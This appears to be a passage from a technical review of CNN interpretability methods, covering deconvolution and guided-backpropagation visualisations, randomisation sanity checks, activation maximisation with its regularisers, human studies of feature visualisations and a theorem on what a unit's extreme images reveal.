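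A more specific test appears only in the 2013 version. Zeiler and Fergus hid the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs, noted which activations rose and which fell, and scored how often these changes differed between dogs. In the fifth layer, the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 when they hid random parts. Hiding an eye therefore had a fairly consistent effect across dogs. By the seventh layer, the difference had nearly gone (about 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random parts), perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

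### The rule at the rectifier

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the projection is almost the same calculation as back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Applied to pixels instead of weights, back-propagation computes how much a small change in each pixel would alter the activation. Both calculations use the filters and the pooling positions in the same way and differ only at the rectifier. Back-propagation blocks a signal on its way down if the rectifier's input was negative on the way up, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's rule blocks a signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), blocks it in either case. The table shows how each of the three rules treats four signals.

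| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier's input on the way up | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Signal on the way down | 5 | 6 | −7 | −8 |
| Passed on by back-propagation | 5 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Passed on by Zeiler and Fergus's rule | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus mention in a footnote that they also tried blocking signals according to the rectifier's input on the forward pass, and that this made the pictures much less clear. Clearer pictures aren't necessarily more faithful, since only back-propagation gives the true effect of each pixel, and its pictures are noisy.

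Springenberg and colleagues also tried the projection on a network without pooling, which has no positions to record. It worked in the first three layers, even without a photograph. Gabor-like stripes appeared only in the third layer of this network, which is unusual. From the higher layers, the projection produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They explain that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and a photograph has to supply the details. They point out that using recorded positions makes the projection depend on a particular photograph, so it does not directly show what the unit has learned. They then added pooling to the trained network to obtain positions, and the method again failed completely when the positions were not used. They caution that adding the pooling after training may have put the method at a disadvantage.

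### Legible pictures from random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layer. After each step they redrew the pictures for a photograph of a bird. The plain gradient's picture changed substantially, while the one from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same to the end. Guided backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable pictures for an X-ray when a network trained to estimate bone age had its weights replaced with random ones.

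They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation, which builds on Zeiler and Fergus's method, but not that method itself. A method that passes the test can still draw edges. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph, also changed a great deal, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that its picture came to resemble a noisy edge detector's output rather than pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues explain how edges can appear in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only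 on the weights and on which nearby rectifiers are active. Pixels in a uniform region share the same pattern of active rectifiers and so get the same value. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up whatever the weights are.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested Zeiler and Fergus's method on networks with random weights. In VGG-16, a deep network with pooling, the method still reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail. In a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, it gave only noise, but the cat appeared when they added pooling.

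### Why the photograph comes back

Suppose a patch consists of two pixels, the first darker than average and the second brighter, written (−1, 1). Take eight filters that point in all directions:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1)

Together the filters add up to (0, 0), a blank patch. Only three of them, (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), respond positively to the patch (−1, 1), and these three add up to (−2, 2), the patch at twice the contrast. For the patch (1, 1), a different set of three responds and adds up to (2, 2). The information about each patch comes from selecting the filters that respond, not from the filters themselves.

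The recorded positions let the projection select filters that match the photograph. If a filter responds positively anywhere in a pooling block, the recorded position is a place where it matches, and the projection puts a copy of the filter there. Without these positions, the projection would put down filters whether they matched or not, and in a random network they would average out to noise.

The rectifier on the way down prevents another kind of cancellation. The weights in the layers above are positive and negative, so in a random network about half the signals that reach the filters are negative. Those signals would subtract filters that matched the photograph and so cancel the ones that the positive signals add. With the negative signals set to zero, only additions remain. For an image patch y and filters wᵢ, the picture is then roughly proportional to

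Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · [wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ

where vᵢ is the signal that reaches filter i from above and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues proved that for guided backpropagation in a random network this sum approaches the original image as the number of filters grows. Zeiler and Fergus's method recovers it less perfectly, since a pooling block sometimes has no positive response, or has several and records only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd texture in its pictures.

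Small filters make the recovery easy. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand random filters are enough for a close match. Far more units would be needed if each took in the whole image. In one experiment with guided backpropagation, 70,000 such units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes the result, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. Patches without edges, for example, may activate few first-layer filters and so be missing from the picture. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the first layer of a trained VGG-16, the guided-backpropagation picture became blurry, but it stayed clean when they randomised only a layer near the top of the convolutional stack. Their criticism is milder than that of Adebayo and colleagues, because it allows that the learned weights have some influence on which parts of the photograph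 appear in the picture.

Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture whichever class score they started from, and so did Zeiler and Fergus's method. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. Each method's picture stayed almost the same, while the gradient's picture changed considerably.

Zeiler and Fergus, however, started from single units in convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to class partly to the first fully connected layer, and Zeiler and Fergus's projections never pass through that layer. Two fourth-layer units could still give different pictures of the same patch. But Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that the meaning of the projections was not entirely clear, and Adebayo and colleagues cite them for the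 finding that some methods of this family distinguish poorly between units.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, pictures from a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The study therefore combined several objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its pictures differed from those of a random network. The method can therefore reflect learned weights when the task requires a choice between objects. Researchers still use the original tests, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

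### What remains without the projections

Zeiler and Fergus chose the nine photographs for each unit by activation alone, so a unit whose patches all show dog faces would have the same patches without the projections. Most of the progression from corners to textures to animals therefore holds despite the criticism, as an account of what the units respond to most strongly. The grass unit is an exception, because its patches looked unrelated and only the projections suggested grass. Zeiler and Fergus could have tested this reading by covering first the grass and then the foreground objects, but their three published occlusion cases don't include that unit. The top nine photographs out of 50,000 also don't show what causes a unit's weaker responses, which could be something else entirely.

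The photographs can't show which feature a unit responds to. Nine dog faces also share fur and dark round spots, and the unit could be responding to the faces, the fur or the spots. The grey square narrows the cause to a region in three images, and masking the eyes and noses has a consistent effect on the fifth layer as a whole. Neither test isolates a feature for a particular unit.

The study also doesn't show how the layer below produces the response. The backward pass estimates the activity of every lower layer on its way to the pixels, so Zeiler and Fergus could have used it to list which second-layer units contributed to the mesh detector's response to a given photograph. But they published only the final pictures, which merge all those contributions.

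Zeiler and Fergus also tested how much the layers matter by removing some from their copy of AlexNet and training each reduced network from scratch. Without layers 3 and 4, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses rose from 18.1% to 22.1%. Without layers 6 and 7 it was 22.4%, and without all four it was 50.1%. These figures show that depth matters, but a network trained without a layer can learn substitutes for it, as the networks with a frozen first layer did in Chowers and Weiss's experiment. Zeiler and Fergus did not switch off single units in the finished network, so their study doesn't show whether its labels depend on the dog-face unit or any other.

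## Synthesising the image that most excites a unit, and testing whether people can use it

Nine photographs of dog faces can't show whether a unit responds to the faces, the fur or the dark round spots, but a synthesised image might. An algorithm starts from random pixels and changes them only in ways that raise the unit's activation, so the image is unlikely to include features that merely accompany the cause in photographs. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced this technique, activation maximisation, in 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), where they prefer it to dataset examples partly because it separates causes from correlates.

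### Climbing towards a higher activation

Training adjusts the weights to fit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network on x and note the activation aᵢ(x) of the chosen unit i.
3. Compute by back-propagation how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that activation. The result, ∂aᵢ/∂x, is the gradient.
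4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Return to step 2.

Olah and colleagues ran this loop 2,560 times for each image. They mostly maximised a unit's whole map instead of its activation at a single position. For a class such as "cheetah", they maximised the class's score rather than the probability the network computes from all the class scores. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which makes the pictures look worse.

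The filter [−1, 0, 1] from the first section shows why the loop needs a restraint. Before the bias and the rectifier, its gradient is −1, 0, 1 whatever the image contains. With a step size of 1, a hundred steps add −100, 0, 100 to the starting noise, and the next hundred add as much again, so the activation has no maximum. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, therefore state the aim as

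x* = arg maxₓ (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

where R(x), the regularisation term, penalises images that have some unwanted property. If R is 0.05 times the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image for the filter is −10, 0, 10, which is the filter itself at ten times the strength. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise describes regularised images that are nearly the same as the filters. In the first layer, the method therefore adds little to printing the weights, but it also works for units whose weights cannot be printed as a picture.

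In practice, Yosinski and colleagues do not compute R. After each uphill step they apply an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

This allows them to use operations that do not correspond to any penalty.

In higher layers the gradient depends on which rectifiers the current image activates, so it changes from step to step and the search can end on one of many peaks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that gradient ascent can only be expected to find a local maximum, so the starting noise affects the result. Yosinski and colleagues make use of this by running the search several times from different noise. The unit can respond strongly despite the differences between the resulting images.

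### Why the bare method produces noise

Without a constraint, the search usually ends in an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit very strongly. A smaller step size doesn't help. The search is working correctly, since the unit does respond to these patterns, just as the cheetah unit responded to television static, but they do not occur in photographs.

Olah and colleagues don't fully understand what causes the patterns, but they suspect pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time. Suppose the filter [1, 1, 1] moves across seven pixels in steps of two. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each count twice. The gradient of the summed responses is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Each step of gradient ascent therefore adds fine stripes to the image, even though the filter itself has no fine detail.

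Yosinski and colleagues offer another tentative explanation. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the widest stripes had an average activation of 90 on photographs, about 17 times the 5.4 average of the five with the finest stripes. A second-layer unit that drew equally on both would need weights about 17 times as large for the fine filters. Back-propagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so a small change in a fine filter's response would affect the unit 17 times as much as the same change in a coarse one's. The gradient with respect to the image would then consist mostly of fine detail, even for a unit that depends equally on both in photographs.

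### What each remedy adds to the picture

Yosinski and colleagues used a close copy of AlexNet and combined four operations. The first shrinks all pixel values slightly, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. The second blurs the image every few steps. The third sets weak pixels to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation, so that the background stays empty. Some of these operations make the search fail or the image harder to read if they are applied too strongly. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. Most of their published images come from a combination that shrinks pixel values by 0.01% per step, blurs the image every fourth step and sets no pixels to zero.

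They could recognise edges, wheels, eyes, faces and bottles in the synthesised images, and could nearly always guess an output unit's class from a set of its images. One fifth-layer unit responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket in one scene. The nine photographs that excited it most contained no flowers, while the synthesised images partly showed them, so in this case synthesis revealed something that the photographs had missed.

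The researchers chose the settings because they made the pictures recognisable, so the pictures' recognisability is weak evidence about the unit. Blurring also removes fine lines from the picture, even when fine lines are what the unit detects. Olah and colleagues note that blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise, and that an edge-preserving filter helps only slightly.

Random shifts and rotations rely on a different assumption, that a real feature still excites the unit after a small movement. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, change its size by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. In the example with seven pixels, the gradient in the middle alternates between 2 and 1. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps the strong and weak positions, so over many steps the gradient there averages 1.5 at every pixel.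 Broad shapes survive this averaging, but the picture would also lose any real preference that depends on exact position.

Olah and colleagues also changed the numbers that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns fₖ, from coarse to fine, and they write it as

x = Σₖ sₖ zₖ fₖ

where sₖ is the typical strength of wave k in photographs and zₖ is the number to adjust. This is called a Fourier parameterisation. A step of plain gradient ascent changes zₖ in proportion to sₖ, and so changes the wave's strength in the image in proportion to sₖ². If a fine wave typically has a tenth of a coarse wave's strength, it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. (Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, evens out the steps in zₖ, which would reduce the factor to roughly ten.) They treat colours in a similar way, so that the three colour values no longer vary together.

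This change affects how fast the search moves in each direction, and therefore which peak it reaches, but unlike a penalty it doesn't move the peaks. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also works as a regulariser. The images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search was only slow. But with all other remedies switched off, the new parameterisation still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

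A single image can also show too little. For one InceptionV1 unit, the search drew two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For each image they compute a table G, whose entry for units i and j multiplies their activations at every position and adds up the products. The table records which units are active together but not where. They then add to the objective the term

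C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where the cosine is 1 if two images have proportional tables. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit mainly detects fur texture. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and even included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. The diversity term has a cost too. It can force unrelated details into the pictures, such as eyes, or make them differ in unnatural ways.

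The strongest remedy searches only among images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results look most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. They place all the methods on a scale from no regularisation to dataset examples, where every image must be a real photograph. Moving towards dataset examples makes the images more realistic but brings back the misleading correlations that synthesis was meant to avoid. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because the researcher has already decided what kind of image would count as an answer.

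More recent methods rely more heavily on photographs. MACO fixes the strength of every wave at the value typical of photographs and lets the search adjust only the position of its stripes. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations to those produced by photographs instead of maximising them. It collects the photographic patches that excite a unit most, records how strongly each unit in some earlier layers responds across them, and adjusts an image until its activations have the same distribution. This prevents endless repetition of one motif, since repetition would produce too many high values. But patches with a bird's beak often contain grass, which the method would also copy, so it weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues report, partly from a study with human participants, that their images are easier to understand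 than those of earlier methods. However, separating the beak from the grass now depends on the relevance estimate rather than on the search.

### Predicting which photograph excites the unit

If synthesised images isolate what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten people who knew convolutional networks. For each of 45 InceptionV1 units, a screen showed nine reference images that excite the unit on one side and nine that leave it as inactive as possible on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and the participant had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Some blocks of trials used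 photographs as reference images, some used images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method, and some had no reference images.

Participants chose correctly in 82% (± 4 points) of trials with synthesised images and 92% (± 2 points) with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. They did not do significantly better on nine units that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen units.

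In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units, Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images. Photographs helped participants more than synthesised images did in every arrangement, including those without examples that leave the unit inactive. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers want to explain how units behave on natural images. The experiment is also a weak test of whether people understand what causes a unit to respond. If all nine reference photographs show dogs and one of the two new ones does too, a participant can pick it without knowing whether the unit responds to faces, fur or spots.

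### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants which of two copies of the same photograph excited a unit more. A uniformly coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covered a different part of each copy. The researchers had tried all positions and chosen the one that reduced the unit's activation most and the one that left it highest. Recognising a dog, for example, no longer helps, because both copies show the same dog.

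The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 crowd workers in each of five groups. One group saw synthesised images, one saw photographs, one saw both, one saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and one saw no reference images. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies.

| Task | No reference images | Synthesised images | Photographs |
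|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, nine references of each kind (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same, a single exciting reference image | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The mixed and blurred references gave 66% to 67% as well. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. A person could score almost as well, 63%, without any reference images by always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, or by always choosing the copy in which it hides the more uniform region.

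Synthesised images raised accuracy by about 7 points over the 60% that people reached without reference images, and photographs helped about as much. This counts against the claim that synthesised images give people a better grasp of what causes a unit to activate. But the test is coarse, because a square of fixed size will often cover both a dog's eyes and the fur around them, and an image that distinguishes the two then gives no advantage. Accuracy also rose when the square's two positions made a larger difference to the activation, so some trials were hard because the two activations were similar.

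### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had developed the synthesis method mainly on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and had tested people on the same network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test, in which people choose between two photographs, to 767 units across nine networks, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. To avoid favouring GoogLeNet, the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, so that the images excited the units to a comparable degree.

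With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not score higher on the more accurate ones. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network. They helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that the noise from the bare method is related to adversarial patterns.

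Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder on two of the networks. Instead of taking the photographs to choose between from the very ends of the unit's range, they took them from the 99th percentile, where the activation is still higher than for 99 photographs in 100. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesised images. The researchers tested only photographic references at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and scores dropped further. The distributions of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the researchers found no sign that the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate kind of behaviour.

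An accuracy of 82% or 92% therefore applies to a unit's strongest and weakest responses. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the exciting photograph was among the 110, out of 50,000, that excited the unit most. When the network labels an ordinary photograph, most of its units respond less strongly than they do to such top-ranked photographs, and people who have seen the images that most excite a unit can predict little about these weaker responses.

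People can also predict a unit's response without knowing how the network computes it. The search would give the same picture for the single filter [−1, 0, 1] and for its two-layer equivalent from the first section, so a participant could predict every response correctly and still not know whether the network uses one layer or two. These tests don't show whether the network's label depends on the unit, or whether the network processes synthesised images the way it processes photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues questioned in 2023.

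### Automated scores and newer tests

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar images look. The project's page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the program's scores correlate well with people's and that it reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. The program can score every unit, but it was built to reproduce the human results and shares the limits of the task that produced them.

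In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that task. They repeated it with two networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the nine photographs that most excite the unit with photographs from the middle of the ranking of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, because they could still see the images that leave the unit inactive and could rule out the photograph that resembled them. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the order reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above and ViT-B/32 27. Small differences between networks in the earlier results are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over synthesised images is more reliable, because Borowski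 and colleagues also found it when they showed no inactive examples.

Newer synthesis methods have also been tested. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gave 174 people a similar choice between two images, using images made by MACO and other methods, and found that accuracy depended on both the method and the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared its own method, EnergyDPS, with MACO and one other method on 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, were shown four images per feature, with the method hidden. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS received the highest ratings from the people and from both models. But the participants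 did not have to predict activations, so a method that turned every feature into a clear picture of the wrong thing would also score well.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthesised image made with MACO, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature is active in each photograph. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in words. The study again used features from sparse autoencoders, taken from six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary classifier. Participants saw the synthesised image, photographs and heatmaps together, so these scores don't measure how much the synthesised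 image contributed. People describing features were on average most confident about those of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions.

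## Whether the network processes synthesised images as it processes photographs

A network labelled television static "cheetah", but that result did not show whether the static activates the cheetah unit by the same route as real photographs of cheetahs. The same question applies to every synthesised image, because researchers use these images to explain what a unit does with photographs. Suppose a cat unit adds the responses of a face detector and a fur detector. A photograph of a cat might give 5 + 5 = 10, and a synthesised image of only dense fur might give 0 + 40 = 40. Someone who saw only the synthesised image would never find out about the face detector.

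In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared activations in every layer of InceptionV1 to look for differences in how it processes synthesised images and photographs. They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about the rest of it.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used units in the last layer because training assigns each one a class, so it is clear what each should respond to. If a synthesised cat shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers, such as paw detectors, as photographs of cats do.

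To compare two images in a given layer, they ranked the activations that each image caused and computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of activation i. The result is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five activations:

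| Image | Activations | Correlation with the first image |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Another photograph of an aeroplane | 6, 8, 4, 2, 0 | 0.9 |
| Photograph of a cat | 3, 8, 6, 5, 1 | 0.4 |
| Synthesised image for "aeroplane" | 40, 60, 5, 10, 20 | 0.5 |

Even photographs of different classes have something in common, so 0.5 means little by itself. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the correlations:

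scaled similarity = (ρ − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

A value of 1 means that the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. In the example, the value is (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2. The synthesised image's much larger activations don't lower the value, because the comparison uses only their ranks.

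Comparing all the validation photographs in all 138 of InceptionV1's layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers computed a sample of the comparisons. They picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each with Olah and colleagues' method, and left out photographs that the network had labelled incorrectly.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different from those for a synthesised cat as from those for a photograph of a pizza. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, showed the same pattern.

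Some rise near the end is expected, because the search pushes the last-layer unit's activation as high as it can, and the layers just below have to supply the input that produces it. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in a late layer can come from different paths through the earlier layers.

### What else could lower the similarity

The comparison depends on where features appear in each image. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 units at each of 112 by 112 positions, so an ear in the top left of one image doesn't match an ear in the bottom right of another. Differences in position also lower the similarity between pairs of photographs, which is the baseline that counts as 1. But photographers tend to centre their subject, whereas synthesised images often repeat a motif across the whole picture, which may lower their scores relative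 to photographs. Averaging each unit's values across all positions before the comparison would remove this effect.

Shared backgrounds also complicate the comparison. Photographs of aeroplanes share the sky as well as the aeroplanes, and the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the aeroplane unit. A synthesised image without sky would therefore correlate less with the photographs, even though synthesis is meant to leave the sky out. In the early layers, where no unit detects anything as specific as a wing, shared backgrounds may account for much of the resemblance within a class. They are a weaker explanation for a correlation near 0 in the middle layers, which have detectors for parts of objects.

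A misleading image can also pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs. The researchers therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be trustworthy. The missing-sky case suggests that a score of 1 isn't strictly necessary either.

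The rescaling also magnifies small errors where the two reference values are close together. If they are 0.02 apart, an error of 0.01 in a correlation changes the scaled similarity by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and averaged the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so its broad shape is more reliable than the value at any one layer.

A reviewer asked whether the synthesised images fail because they are unlike anything in the training data, so the researchers recomputed the two reference values with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks typically label 10 to 15% fewer of its photographs correctly. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar object remained much more alike than a synthesised image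 and an ImageNet photograph of the same class. This suggests that being unfamiliar does not by itself make images take scattered routes through the network.

Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore don't explain the result, but NINCO's images are still photographs, with the usual edges, shading and textures. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that synthesised images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. Comparing paintings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control, because paintings keep the subject but change the fine detail.

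The most important limit is that the researchers tested only last-layer units, for ten output classes of one network, and did not directly test images synthesised for edge or curve detectors. A last-layer unit depends on all the layers before it, so synthesised images and photographs have the most room to activate it by different routes. The question hardly arises for an edge detector in the first layer, because only one set of weights lies between the pixels and the unit. A curve detector a few layers up is somewhere in between. Researchers could run the same check on it by using the photographs that excite it most in place of a class.

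### Two units with the same extremes

Better images might pass the check, but the theorem applies even to a perfect search, one that finds the images that excite a unit most and least and reports both activations. It concerns how well someone could use that information to predict the unit's response to a new image.

Suppose two units each take only two pixels as input, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1. The first computes 0.9a + 0.1b and the second 0.1a + 0.9b. Both have their highest activation, 1, for two white pixels, (1, 1), and their lowest, 0, for two black pixels, (0, 0), so the synthesised images and their activations are the same for both units. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Anyone who predicts the response to (1, 0) from the synthesised images and their activations has to give the same answer for both units, and so will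 be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

With rectifiers the gap can be as large as the unit's whole range. Let x be the contrast of a pattern, from 0 to 1, and compare

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0, while f₂ has already reached 1. The first responds only to strong versions of the pattern and the second responds fully even to weak ones. (Both have flat stretches, so other values of x tie for the highest or lowest point. A very slight slope would remove the ties and barely change anything else.)

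The proof by Geirhos and colleagues uses pairs of this kind. Without looking at any image, one can guess the midpoint between the lowest activation, f_min, and the highest, f_max, and be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. They prove that no rule that predicts activations from the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extreme images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

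Knowing something about the function in advance might make better predictions possible. Geirhos and colleagues considered ten classes of function and asked whether, for each class, the function's extremes are enough to predict a new response exactly, to predict it within a chosen error, or at least to tell whether it will be closer to the highest or the lowest activation.

| What one knows about the function | Exact or approximate value | Closer to the highest or the lowest |
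|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| It consists of linear pieces | no | no |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | no | no |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | no | no |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | no | only for small L |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | no | no |
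| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

"No" in this table means that no prediction is guaranteed, though some may still be accurate. Convexity helps a little, because it reduces the error that the researchers prove is unavoidable from half of the range to a quarter. A limit L on the rate of change helps if it is tight, because the response then cannot move far from an extreme within a short distance. The guarantee is lost once L is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme images.

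The row for a weighted sum of several pixels may look surprising, since such a function is as simple as a unit can be. The two-pixel example shows why the answer is still no. (The proof in the appendix counts two-pixel sums with their lowest point at (0, 0) among those that can be recovered exactly. The example contradicts this when the highest point is at (1, 1), but the table's answer stands.)

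A regularised search can do better on weighted sums, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Subtracting ½(a² + b²) from each activation in the two-pixel example changes the best images to (0.9, 0.1) for the first unit and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. These are the units' weights, just as the regularised image for [−1, 0, 1] was the filter. Beyond the first layer, though, a unit's best image need not be proportional to any set of weights, because rectifiers lie between the pixels and the unit.

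### Predictions that succeed anyway

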